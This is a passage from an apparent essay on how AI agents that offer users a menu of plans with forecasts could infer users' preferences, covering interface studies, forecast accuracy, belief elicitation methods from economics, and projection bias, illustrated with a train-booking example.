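Finally, the program should keep an exact copy of what it displayed. If it later improves its forecasts to 0.90 and 0.85 and overwrites the old ones, an analyst who reads the updated file will put v above $1,200 instead of $400, just like the analyst who assumed that travellers know the true chances. Storing the original numbers is not enough if the screen rounded them or replaced them with words. If both plans appeared as "usually on time", the traveller never saw a difference of 0.15. The record should include the wording and order of the plans, any details the user opened, and any changes they made before choosing.

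### What present interfaces show

Many AI agents already let users inspect a plan first. In the "plan mode" of coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, the agent and the programmer agree on what to do before the agent starts. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a similar feature for Microsoft Excel with 24 spreadsheet users. Each participant did one task with the plan mode and a comparable one with an agent that started work immediately. Half the participants created a budget and a schedule, while the others used data to plan a holiday and pick a film. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then displayed at most seven one-sentence steps, which users could edit, reorder or run in part. It did not show them a forecast of how the spreadsheet would turn out.

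Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly on the screen, although 14 praised the option. Most participants preferred plan mode, but the finished spreadsheets were similar. Twenty-two participants were very satisfied with the result with plan mode, compared with 23 without it. Kumar and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to go along with what a machine suggests. The participants who left the plan alone may just as well have liked it. The display included no alternative plan or predicted result, so an observer can't tell which explanation is right.

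In the same study, participants seemed to react more to results than to steps. They voiced an average of 0.7 requirements after seeing a plan and 1.3 after seeing the resulting spreadsheet, although the agent's questions had already drawn out 4.1. When the agent skipped planning, they voiced 3.1 after seeing the spreadsheet. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study was not designed to compare the two and the questions came before the plan. Six participants ran the first part of a plan before deciding about the rest. Running part of a plan is a good substitute for a forecast when the user can undo the work, but not for something like a journey, where the user can't go halfway and then switch to the other plan.

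*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for agents that operate ordinary software by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The interface keeps an editable list of steps in view, and users can correct the remaining steps while the agent works, for example by marking the right button on a screenshot. Working alone, the agent failed fully or partly on 26 of 38 difficult tasks. With human help, averaging about two interventions per task, it did better on 23 of those 26 and fully completed 17. Some might have gone better on a second attempt even without help. Users saw the planned steps but no predicted outcomes. Participants in an earlier six-person study found it hard to form an accurate idea of a proposed plan before the agent carried it out, so even users who read the steps may not know what to expect.

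Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, surveyed the designs more broadly. They reviewed 11 agents announced in 2024 and 2025, interviewed 8 practitioners, and watched 20 people use a mock agent, secretly operated by a researcher, to book holiday rentals or shop online. They sorted what designers need to consider into 21 subcategories. The features they list include previews of the agent's next action, overall plans, and warnings about risky actions, but not forecasts of how each of several plans would turn out. The sessions with the mock agent produced no new subcategories, but this is weak evidence that users don't miss such forecasts, because people rarely ask for a feature they have never seen and the researchers were checking an existing scheme.

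These interfaces mainly help users keep an agent under control. It would be hard to infer preferences from a record of which plans users approved, because the record would contain no outcomes or probabilities to show what they expected.

### How good the simulations are

To forecast outcomes, an agent needs a world model, a system that predicts what will follow from an action. Much of the research on world models is about training agents rather than informing people. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that agents should do most of their practice inside such models when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. Yang also wants the models to predict how much time and computing an action will take, which would be useful to show people choosing among plans too.

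An agent may use an accurate simulator badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine AI models a simulator to consult before acting in tasks such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes into place. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. On average, six of the nine models did worse with access to it, one did the same and two did slightly better. Requiring the models to consult it made their results even worse. Some models rarely used the simulator, while others ran repeated simulations without making progress. GPT-5, the newest model tested, improved from 0.47 to 0.48 on average, and more recent models may do better.

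When the agent offers a menu of plans with forecasts, the user compares them, which avoids some of these failures. But the agent still decides what to simulate. It might simulate the train journey and forget the walk from the station, so even an exact forecast could leave out what matters to the user. Qian and colleagues also found that agents tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess, which could entrench a mistake. They recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing the results, much as a user does with a menu of plans.

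The forecasts shown with a menu of plans have to be accurate about the difference between the plans, and a model with a good overall record may still get that difference wrong. The traveller should take A only if its advantage is above 60/800 = 0.075. The table below shows which plan the traveller would choose if they believed each of three forecasts.

| | Chance on time, A | Chance on time, B | Error for each plan | Advantage of A | Traveller's pick |
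|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 0.90 | 0.85 | none | 0.05 | B |
| Shown forecast | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | A |
| Gloomy forecast | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | B |
| Nearly exact forecast | 0.915 | 0.835 | 0.015 | 0.08 | A |

Although the gloomy forecast has the largest errors, it leads to the right plan. The nearly exact forecast leads to the wrong one because the two plans are close in value, and it slightly overestimates the worse plan and underestimates the better one.

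*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2026) proves a general version of this point. A world model can predict every step with arbitrarily small error and still rank two actions in the wrong order. It can also value every course of action correctly while being as wrong as possible about what happens next, if its errors concern details that don't affect the outcome. The paper therefore proposes that an agent should act on its world model's ranking only when the predicted advantage is larger than the possible error in that comparison. The earlier bound on the traveller's perceived gap works in much the same way.

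They tested the rule on small AI models that call software tools, using a world model that suggested changes to the agent's actions and predicted the consequences. One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded in an average of 63 per cent of tasks across three benchmarks without the suggestions, 51 per cent when it accepted all of them, and 92 per cent when it accepted only those that passed the test. The paper is still under review, and poor suggestions, as well as poor predictions, may explain why accepting everything did badly.

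A travel program can't apply the rule directly, because it doesn't know v and so can't say how much an advantage is worth. It can instead show the traveller a range for A's advantage. If each displayed chance may be wrong by 0.05, that advantage could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, and a traveller with v = 800 can see that B might be the better plan. The range represents the uncertainty better than a single figure, but it makes the choice less informative. If the traveller picks A, the observer doesn't know what advantage they assumed, and can conclude only that v is above 60/0.25 = $240.

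Narrowing the range takes a lot of data. After 350 observed trips on each plan, the estimated difference would typically be wrong by about 0.025, and halving that error would take 1,400 trips on each. Zhu and colleagues likewise find that, in general, confirming an advantage half as large takes about four times as much evidence. Simulating both plans under the same traffic and weather helps, because any mistake that affects both equally cancels out.

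Equal errors can still mislead a traveller who can choose to stay at home. The pessimistic forecast makes B look worth $480 instead of $560, so someone who values joining by phone at $500 would wrongly stay at home.

Experience corrects such errors slowly, partly because users only see the results of the plans they pick. A user who takes A learns how often A is late, but not how B would have done on the same days. Zhu and colleagues prove that even an unlimited record of what an agent did may not be enough to tell whether its losses came from a bad world model or from bad use of a good one, because the answer can depend on actions the agent never took. In their experiments, guesses from such a record were right about half the time, no better than chance, but became fully accurate once the researchers gathered evidence on the untried action. A travel program could get the missing evidence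 about B from the records of travellers who took it.

### Whether users believe the forecasts

Even a good forecast shown on the screen may differ from what the user expects. None of the three interface studies displayed a probability, so none measured whether people believed one. Most spreadsheet users left the first plan unchanged, which suggests that many people will accept what an agent proposes, but they may do so without believing a forecast about it. A hurried traveller, for example, might pick the plan at the top of the list without reading either percentage.

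Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, studied a related belief. Twelve people in the UK each helped build an AI agent to answer questions about household energy as they would. They corrected a written description of themselves, tried the agent on a few scenarios and revised the description where the answers were wrong. Fell later surveyed the people and the agents separately on new scenarios, and agreement was mixed. The agents gave more similar answers than the people did, expressed stronger opinions and never chose the neutral option. On a proposal to slow down electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. The participants did not see these comparisons, and in the same survey 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

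Fell suggests several reasons for the participants' confidence. They had seen the agent's answers only in scenarios where it did well or where they could correct it. They may have taken general statements as personal ones, as people do with horoscopes, and they may have wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped make it. He calls the process an "overtrust engine". The sample is small. Fell also warns that people's views on unfamiliar questions shift, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the agent was wrong about them. The agents also stood in for people rather than predicting the results of plans.

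The first of these reasons would still apply to plan forecasts. Suppose a traveller keeps asking for changes until the program shows a 0.95 chance of arriving on time at an acceptable price. They have seen the forecast improve several times but have never seen it tested. The work they put in may make them trust it more, even though asking for revisions doesn't make the simulator more accurate. It may also favour plans whose chances the simulator overestimates.

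Some of Fell's participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. A forecast display could also change people's minds if it made one outcome more vivid than another. A traveller who watches a simulation of themselves walking in late may start to care more about punctuality. Their choice would then reflect this added concern, which may not last until the next trip. A designer can limit this effect by presenting the same outcomes in the same format for every plan.

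## Measuring what the user expected

Even a complete record of what a program displayed may not show what the traveller expected. Economists have usually relied on assumptions about people's expectations. Manski argued in 2004 that they should instead measure expectations by asking people for probabilities in surveys. He had concluded that choice data alone were not enough to study decisions made with partial information. Survey answers would let researchers relax their assumptions about expectations, or at least test them.

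Manski's review of research on schooling shows how arbitrary the assumptions about students' expectations had been. One study from 1971 assumed that a student choosing a college subject expects to earn the average income of an earlier cohort who chose it. Another, from 1979, assumed that young people know how income depends on ability and other characteristics. In a third, from 1983, Manski and a co-author assumed that students judge a college by their own test score and the average score there. The same enrolment figures could imply different preferences under each assumption.

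Wrong expectations can greatly affect behaviour. *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) cites survey research which found that people's beliefs about how long they will live differ substantially from actuarial statistics. The discrepancy led young people to save 30 per cent too little and retirees to spend their savings 15 per cent more slowly.

Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, asked women how likely they thought various outcomes, such as pregnancy or a sexually transmitted disease, were with each method of contraception, and combined their answers with the methods they had chosen. She found that effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most. In the working-paper version, *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, she reports that the women's expectations were consistent with actual outcomes on average but varied widely among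 them.

The usual assumption can fail even when travellers' beliefs are right on average. Suppose plan A is 0.10 more likely than plan B to arrive on time and costs $60 more. Half the travellers believe the advantage is 0.15 and half believe it is 0.05. The first group picks A if v, the value they place on punctuality, is above $400, and the second only if v is above $1,200. An analyst who assumes that everyone knows the true figure will use a threshold of $600, which is wrong for every traveller.

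In later work in Mozambique, Miller, de Paula and Valente estimated that correcting women's beliefs about the risk of pregnancy without contraception could considerably increase contraceptive use. An experiment that compared each woman's own answers with one another gave similar results. *Subjective expectations*, a working paper from the project, explains why they suspected that women's beliefs were wrong. Of women who want to avoid pregnancy but use no contraception, 44 per cent give infrequent sex, breastfeeding or the absence of periods as the main reason, and may wrongly think their risk is low. An observer who assumed that they knew the risk might conclude that they didn't much mind becoming pregnant.

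### Asking for probabilities

*Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews how researchers word questions about expectations. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey, asks people for the percent chance that they will live to 75 or beyond, and the percent chance that they will be working full-time after 62. The second answer is harder to interpret because it can depend on both whether a job will be available and whether the person would take it.

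If a travel program asks, "What is the chance that you'll be at the meeting by nine?", the answer mixes the traveller's view of the trains with a guess about which plan they will pick. The program should instead ask what the chance would be if they took plan A, and then ask the same about plan B.

This method takes the user a few seconds, but it assumes that they have a probability in mind and will report it honestly and precisely. People often round, and small rounding errors matter when the plans are close. If the traveller answers 95 and 80 per cent, rounding each to the nearest five, A's advantage could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20. If they would pay up to $120 more for A, v could then be anywhere from $600 to $1,200. A better question is how many more times in a hundred A would get them there on time. An answer of 15, also rounded to the nearest five, puts the advantage between 0.125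 and 0.175 and v between about $690 and $960.

Some people have no exact probability in mind. Manski suggests letting them give a range, which is more honest than forcing them to invent a number. The observer can then only put a bound on v, as with a displayed range.

When an agent shows users a forecast and then asks what they expect, the most likely failure is that they repeat the number they have just read. A traveller who has seen "95 per cent" can type 95 without believing it, and that answer looks the same as one from a traveller who does believe it.

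### Offering bets

A bet gives the user a reason to consult their own beliefs. Köszegi and Rabin describe a procedure based on one that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Suppose a traveller gives probability p to the train in plan A arriving on time. The traveller names a cutoff, q, and the program then draws a random number, r, between 0 and 1.

If r falls below q, the traveller gets a bet on punctuality, which pays $1 with probability 1 − r if the train is on time and nothing if it is late. Otherwise they get a bet on lateness, which pays $1 with probability r if the train is late and nothing if it is on time. The overall chance of winning is p(1 − r) with the first bet and (1 − p)r with the second. The first is better when

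p(1 − r) > (1 − p)r

p − pr > r − pr

p > r

So the traveller wants to bet on punctuality for every r below p and on lateness for every r above it. Only a cutoff of q = p always gives them the bet they want. If their p is 0.90 but they report q = 0.95, a draw of r = 0.92 gives them the bet on punctuality, which has a 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.072 chance of winning. The bet on lateness would have had a 0.10 × 0.92 = 0.092 chance.

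Since the prize is always $1, the traveller's attitude to larger and smaller sums doesn't affect the answer. But the procedure assumes that they want the highest overall chance of winning and that the dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the train is late. Köszegi and Rabin also settle all the uncertainty at the same moment, to avoid complications from combining one gamble with another.

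The main practical drawback is that the penalty for a careless answer is tiny. Whenever r falls between p and q, the traveller gets the worse bet, which lowers their chance of winning by |r − p|. Averaged over all draws, the loss is (q − p)²/2 of the prize. For someone who says 0.95 instead of 0.90, that is 0.00125, or about 12 cents on a prize of $100. Few people booking a train would study the rules to save so little. The program also has to learn whether the train was on time. The bet should be on the train rather than on the traveller, who could otherwise win by delaying on purpose.

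### When the user already has a stake

The traveller already cares whether the train is late. If a dollar is worth the same to them either way, this doesn't affect their choice between the bets, because arriving on time adds v to their utility whichever bet they hold. But being late may also change how much a dollar is worth to them. For example, a traveller who loses a contract by arriving late may need the money more.

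Suppose a dollar is worth k times as much to the traveller if the train is late. They will switch bets where p(1 − q) = k(1 − p)q, or

q/(1 − q) = (1/k) × p/(1 − p)

The cutoff then understates the odds of arriving on time by a factor of k. With k = 1.5, someone who puts the probability of arriving on time at 0.95 for plan A and 0.80 for plan B will give cutoffs of about 0.93 and 0.73. A's advantage will appear to be 0.20 instead of 0.15, and an observer who uses that figure will underestimate v.

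Tsakas shows that other common procedures have the same weakness, including the quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error in the reported probability. He also points out that professional investors may hold portfolios that nobody else can see, so the forecasts other people rely on may partly reflect the investors' stakes. Similarly, when partisan voters overrate their candidate's chances in a paid survey, some of the apparent overconfidence may arise because money would be worth more to them if their side won.

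His remedy uses a second event, which he calls a proxy. In the earlier example of the woman with a paralysed husband, the proxy was whether he received the trial drug or a placebo. Suppose her bets on this, paid only if he recovers, show that she gives a recovered husband a 0.80 chance of having had the drug. A second set of bets, paid only if he stays paralysed, gives 0.40. She knows that the overall chance of getting the drug was 0.50, so if x is her probability that he recovers,

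0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50

which gives x = 0.25. This figure includes the chance that the drug helped. To find what she believed before the trial, Tsakas looks at the cases in which he took the placebo. She gives recovery with the placebo a probability of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and the placebo itself has a probability of 0.50, so her original belief was 0.05/0.50 = 0.10.

The method requires four conditions. The person must not care about the proxy once the main event is settled, and she must believe the stated odds of the proxy. The proxy must be related to the main event, because otherwise the two conditional answers would be equal and the equation could not be solved for x. At least one result of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. If she worried about a placebo effect, this last condition would fail, and Tsakas would choose a different proxy, such as a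 gene that half of men carry.

Once an observer knows a person's beliefs, he can infer from her ordinary bets how much money is worth to her in each case. In the earlier example, the woman's indifference about insurance implied a 0.90 chance of recovery if money was worth the same to her either way. Given her actual belief of 0.10, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. The numbers are only illustrative, and that ratio seems implausible for a real person, but the example shows how far ordinary bets can mislead an observer about someone's beliefs.

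The proxy method also magnifies errors. If the wife says 0.45 instead of 0.40, her original belief is calculated as about 0.06, and if she says 0.35, it is calculated as about 0.13. The questions are also difficult because she has to reason backwards from a result to its possible cause.

Where no natural proxy exists, Tsakas shows how to construct one. For plan A, the program could collect several independent predictions of whether the train will be late, mix them with an equal number of random ones, and show the traveller one prediction drawn from the mixture. It would also state what share of the predictions with that answer were genuine. The traveller would then place two bets on whether the prediction shown was genuine, one that applies if the train is late and one that applies if it is on time. This is a lot to ask of someone buying a ticket, and it requires the traveller to trust the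 program's stated odds. The program may be asking because it doesn't know whether the traveller trusts its figures.

### Varying how much the user knows

Researchers can also separate preferences from beliefs without asking anyone for a probability. Andrew and Adams (2025) did this in *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education* with about 4,500 caregivers of adolescent girls in Rajasthan, India. Nearly 79 per cent of the caregivers had never attended school, so questions about percentages would have been hard to answer. Andrew and Adams instead described hypothetical daughters and asked the caregivers what they would choose for these girls.

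In one set of questions, which they call ex post, each option gave a girl's age and education at marriage and the characteristics of the groom. The options left nothing uncertain, so the choices depended only on preferences. In the other set, called ex ante, a groom made an offer and the respondent accepted or refused it without knowing what offers would follow. Refusing is worth more to someone who expects better offers later, so these choices also depended on beliefs. According to Andrew's (2019) slides on the project, a random half of the respondents answered each set. The two halves should therefore have had similar preferences on average, so the researchers could use the preferences from the first set to infer beliefs from the second.

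In a simplified case, grooms are of either low or high quality, and parents who refuse an early offer always get one late offer, which they must accept. Let a late marriage have utility 0 if the groom is of low quality and 1 if he is of high quality. Suppose the ex post choices imply a utility of 0.4 for an early marriage to a low-quality groom. If parents believe that the later groom will be of high quality with probability π, refusing is worth π × 1 + (1 − π) × 0 = π. If they accept and refuse early offers from low-quality grooms equally often, π must be 0.4. Andrew and Adams prove a more general result for decisions that unfold over a limited number of periods and end when the person accepts an option.

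They found that parents disliked college education when the marriage match was held fixed, but believed it greatly improved a girl's chance of a good match. An observer who saw only that parents sent their daughters to college might have concluded that they valued college for itself. In simulations without this belief, the number of girls still in school at 16 fell by 60 per cent.

Five years later, the researchers asked the same families what had happened. The estimates had implied that 23 per cent of the daughters would still be in school at age 18, and 25 per cent were. The estimates slightly overpredicted marriages after 18, perhaps because of the pandemic. The close match on schooling supports the estimated preferences and beliefs together, but it is weaker evidence for the beliefs alone, since errors in the two could have offset each other.

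A travel program could use the same method. The traveller first states how much more they would pay to arrive on time than to arrive late, if either result were certain. If the answer is $800, that is v. They then state how much extra they would pay for plan A given the displayed forecasts. If the answer is $120, they must believe that A's advantage in the probability of arriving on time is 120/800 = 0.15. As before, the second answer alone could not separate this belief from v.

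The method requires people to value each outcome the same in both kinds of question, and to answer hypothetical questions as they would real ones. If the traveller finds certainty especially appealing and answers $1,000 to the first question, the observer will overestimate v and put the believed advantage at 0.12. Each person in Rajasthan answered only a few questions, and measuring one person's beliefs would take many more, so Andrew and Adams recommend the method mainly for comparing average preferences and beliefs across groups.

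### Learning from sequences of choices

Sometimes researchers can't ask people what they expected, as with old records. An and colleagues show that a sequence of choices can still reveal people's beliefs if each choice affects later ones. They apply this to married women deciding whether to take paid work, a decision that also affects the household's income in later years.

In the last year before she must retire, a woman has no future earnings to consider, so her decision depends only on how she likes working and staying at home that year. In earlier years it also depends on what she expects working to do for later income. An and colleagues use the logit choice rule, in which the probability of an option rises smoothly with its advantage over the others. Under this rule,

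log(chance of working / chance of staying home) = u(work) − u(home) + β × (expected future value if she works − expected future value if she stays home)

Here u is utility in the current year, and β is the weight given to the next year relative to this one. Suppose half of the women in an income group work in their last year. The left side is then 0, so working and staying at home are equally attractive in themselves. If about 60 per cent work in the year before, the left side is 0.4, all of which must come from the effect they expect working to have on the next year. If a high income next year is worth 2 units more than a low one and β is 1, the women must believe that working raises the chance of a high income by 0.4/2 = 0.20.

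This gives only the difference between two beliefs. To find the beliefs themselves, An and colleagues assume that the analyst already knows some of them, for example because people's expectations are correct in an extreme situation. They also assume that β is known and that beliefs stay fixed over time, which rules out learning. If the last year is missing from the data, they compare changes between earlier years, so that current utility cancels out. With three income groups, the method needs six consecutive years of choices, or four if the analyst knows everything the women expect from one of the two options.

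An and colleagues estimate from American household data that women with low incomes were too optimistic about their income rising. With correct expectations, women with low and middle incomes would have been more likely to work, and women with high incomes less likely. These results depend on a further assumption that one option gives the same utility at every income. The researchers acknowledge that this common simplification can bias predictions about new situations.

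A sequence of choices would reveal little about the traveller, because one trip barely affects the next and each new display may change what the traveller expects. The method could work better for an agent that manages a long project, where early choices limit later ones, if the user's beliefs remain stable.

### Accepting a range of answers

An analyst who doesn't know what information users had can still ask which preferences remain possible. Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, make almost no assumption about what people knew when they chose. They assume only that people start from the same beliefs, update them correctly on whatever information they get, and pick the option with the highest expected utility.

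Suppose half of all days are snowy, and plan A's advantage is 0.15 on snowy days and 0.05 on the others. The travellers all have the same v and know these figures, but they may not know the day's weather. A costs $60 more, and they choose it on 70 per cent of trips. An analyst's conclusion about v depends on what the analyst assumes the travellers know.

| What the analyst assumes about the travellers | Values of v that fit |
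|---|---|
| They always know whether it will snow | $1,200 |
| They know only the average advantage, 0.10 | $600 |
| They may have any information about snow | about $494 to $1,200 |

Each of the first two assumptions gives a single figure because choices are split only if some travellers are indifferent. Under the third, a weather service might issue a warning before every snowy day and 40 per cent of the others, or 70 per cent of all days. After a warning, A's expected advantage is (0.50 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.05)/0.70, or about 0.121, so travellers will pick A if v is above about $494. Without a warning, the advantage is 0.05, so they will pick B if v is below $1,200. Any v between these limits fits the data, and no other kind of information would widen this range.

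Gualdani and Sinha avoid the infeasible task of checking every possible kind of information separately by imagining a mediator who knows everything and recommends an option to each person. For a given v, they ask whether some pattern of recommendations would match the observed choices and be one that everyone is content to follow. A computer can check this quickly with linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, and repeat the check for other values of v.

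They applied the method to the British general election of 2017. Their model assumed that voters knew how far they stood from each party on a few prominent issues, but might be unsure about the candidates and more technical questions. Assuming instead that voters knew everything, or nothing, about these matters led to several conclusions about voters' preferences that did not clearly hold without that assumption. In simulations, wrong assumptions about information could also produce estimates far from the truth.

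The approach requires nothing from users, but the range may be too wide to guide a decision. The range can also exclude the true value when people are misled as well as uninformed. In the example, the travellers' expectations are right on average. Suppose instead that v is $500 and they all believe a display that shows A with an advantage of 0.15 every day. They will always pick A, and an analyst using the true weather figures will conclude that v is at least $600. If users may believe a wrong forecast, the analyst should also allow for expectations that are wrong on average. The earlier bound for a traveller whose believed advantage lay between 0.05 and 0.15 does this, because it holds whether or not the belief was correct.

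### Choosing a method

An agent that can ask only one or two questions should ask directly. It should first ask how many more times in a hundred the user thinks plan A would arrive on time than plan B, and then how much extra they would pay for A. Answers of 15 and $120 give v = $120 / 0.15 = $800. Bets and proxies take too long to explain for a single booking. The agent needn't ask on every trip, because v should carry over from one trip to the next.

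If the first answer exactly matches the display, the user may only be repeating it. The agent can then ask how much more they would pay to arrive on time rather than late if both were certain. The answer gives an estimate of v that doesn't depend on the forecast, though the question is hypothetical. If the estimate is close to $800, the user probably believed the display. If it is nearer $1,600, they may have believed only half of the displayed advantage, or exaggerated how much they would pay.

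A designer with many users can vary disclosure as Andrew and Adams did. One random group chooses between outcomes that are certain and another between plans with forecasts, and nobody has to answer more than a few questions. The designer can also check unpaid answers by paying a small sample of users to bet. Some users can be asked for their expectations before they see the display and others afterwards, and the difference helps to estimate how much weight people give to the forecast. For old logs that lack these questions, the designer can use the range method to find which conclusions hold whatever users knew, as long as they were not misled.

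The designer will have to measure users' expectations again after changing the forecasts or the way the program presents them. Koşar and O'Dea warn that if researchers don't also model how people form expectations, the researchers' predictions will assume that those expectations stay the same when circumstances change. Group averages can also be wrong for individuals, as the contraception survey showed. Before a program makes an expensive booking for someone based on the average belief of similar travellers, it should ask that person first.

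## Mistakes about one's own future tastes

A user can know exactly what a plan will bring and still misjudge how much they will like it. Suppose the program has corrected its forecasts, and the traveller knows the true chances of arriving on time, 0.90 for plan A and 0.85 for plan B. The traveller is booking an hour after walking in late to another meeting, and being on time feels worth $2,000. By the day of the trip the embarrassment will have faded, and being on time will be worth the usual $800. If the traveller settles on $1,400, halfway between the two, A's advantage of 0.05 seems worth $70, which is more than the extra $60 A costs, so they pick A. On the day, the advantage is worth only $40, so A leaves them $20 worse off than B would have.

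An observer who knows what the traveller expected will conclude that v, the value of punctuality, is above 60/0.05 = $1,200. The traveller did value punctuality that highly while booking, but a program that uses the figure for later trips will overpay. Asking the traveller for probabilities would not reveal the problem, because the probabilities are right.

### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that such errors follow a pattern. People usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change, so they expect their future tastes to be too much like their present ones. In the simplest version of the model,

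predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here c is the outcome, s is the state the person will be in when it happens, and s′ is the state they are in now. A state can be anything that affects tastes, such as hunger, mood or an acquired habit. The weight α runs from 0, for someone who predicts their tastes correctly, to 1, for someone who assumes their tastes will not change. The traveller has α = 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 800 + 0.5 × 2,000 = $1,400. They would still have picked A in the same mood with any α above one third.

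In this model, people correctly foresee what state they will be in. The traveller knows that the embarrassment will fade but still gives it too much weight. Loewenstein and colleagues say it would make little difference to assume instead that people underestimate how much their state will change.

The model also explains why people abandon plans even when they have learned nothing new. A student who underestimates how addictive cigarettes are may start smoking under stress, intending to stop after graduation, and then find that stopping has become much harder.

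Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a single α is too simple for general use. It implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at imagining thirst and addiction. It also rules out a person who can imagine hunger well when full but cannot imagine fullness when hungry. An α estimated from a user's food orders may therefore be a poor guide to their travel bookings.

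### Evidence from snacks, coats and cars

Some of the clearest evidence concerns hunger, which everyone has experienced many times. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. They asked either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when people were hungry, and also varied which of these two times of day the snack would arrive. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

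| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

If people choose correctly when their present and future states match, the right figures are 78 per cent for a hungry future and 26 per cent for a full one. Hungry people choosing for a full future came down only to 42 per cent, and full people choosing for a hungry future went up only to 56 per cent. These errors are about 31 and 42 per cent, respectively, of the gap between the two right figures. The figures are shares of people rather than utilities, so the errors do not measure α, but the effect of present hunger was clearly not trivial.

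Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for the same error in records of catalogue orders for cold-weather items. Someone who orders a coat because today is freezing is more likely to find later that they do not want it, so orders placed on colder days should come back more often. They estimated that a 30°F drop on the day of the order raises the probability of a return by 3.95 per cent, so about 104 items come back for every 100 that would have otherwise. The effect is small, but the estimate leaves out buyers who regret the coat and keep it because returning it is a nuisance.

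Later research on cars supports the same conclusion. Schilbach's lecture slides *Psychology and Economics* (2020) summarise work by Meghan Busse and colleagues on how the weather on the day of purchase affects which cars people buy. Buyers chose more convertibles in good weather and more four-wheel-drive vehicles in bad weather, although a car lasts through many seasons. People who bought convertibles in good weather were also more likely to return them, which is hard to explain if a sunny test drive had given them an accurate idea of how pleasant a convertible is.

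Weather is an imperfect test of projection bias because it can also change what people expect to happen. Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance ticket orders at an outdoor cinema, describe two alternative explanations. People may assume that present conditions will continue, or present conditions may draw their attention to certain features of an option. A coat buyer who wrongly expects the cold to last has made a mistake that a better forecast could correct. One who expects a mild month and still overvalues the coat has misjudged their own tastes. Asking buyers what weather they expect would help an observer who is inferring their preferences to tell these mistakes apart.

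Repeated offers make the problem worse. Suppose a pass for the quiet carriage covers ten trips and costs $100. Quiet is equally likely to be worth $2 or $14 a trip to the traveller, depending on their mood, so the pass is worth $80 on average and they should not buy it. With α = 0.5, the pass seems worth $50 on an indifferent day and $110 on a day when they crave quiet. If the program offers the pass once, the traveller has an even chance of buying it by mistake. If it offers the pass on five separate days, the chance rises to 31/32, or about 97 per cent, because they will buy it if they crave quiet on any of those days.

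Loewenstein and colleagues prove a general result for durable goods: people with several opportunities to buy tend to buy too much, because they can still buy after wrongly refusing but often cannot undo a wrong purchase. A program that records only the purchase will infer that the pass is worth at least $100 to the traveller. It should also record the refusals and what it can about the circumstances of each choice.

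### Predicting feelings

Psychologists have studied similar errors by comparing people's predictions of how an event would make them feel with reports from people who lived through it. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people without kidney disease predicted that life on long-term dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Patients on dialysis rated their own lives 0.56. Other researchers followed the same people over time, asking patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later with and without one. Those who received a transplant had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who did not had a higher one. Assistant professors likewise overestimated how much a tenure decision would affect them in the long run, although Schilbach notes that they predicted its immediate impact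 fairly accurately.

Critics have offered two other explanations for these results. One is that patients may use the scale differently, so that 0.56 from someone on dialysis does not mean the same as 0.56 from a healthy person. But when researchers defined the points on the scale more precisely, the gap between patients and others grew. The other is a focusing illusion, in which a question about dialysis makes people think only about dialysis and forget the rest of life. But when researchers encouraged healthy people to think about other parts of life, their estimates of patients' quality of life fell even further below what patients reported. Asking people to think about how they would adapt sometimes brought their predictions closer to patients' reports, which supports the view that people underestimate adaptation.

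Experiments with coffee mugs use prices instead of rating scales. People who had been given a mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, whereas people without one would pay $1.85. The experimenters rewarded each group for guessing the other's price accurately. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups knew that owning a mug changes its value but underestimated how much. Because these guesses were about other people, they are less direct evidence about how people predict their own tastes. In a related study, people imagined owning a mug and said what they would sell it for. After they received one, they asked for significantly more.

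People sometimes mispredict even the direction in which their tastes will change. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible example, because people seem to expect to get used to it but often find it more irritating over time. A program should therefore not assume that users always overestimate how much a lasting change will affect them. Someone who chooses a hotel beside a busy road for a month may be underestimating how much the noise will bother them.

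### Asking in the right state

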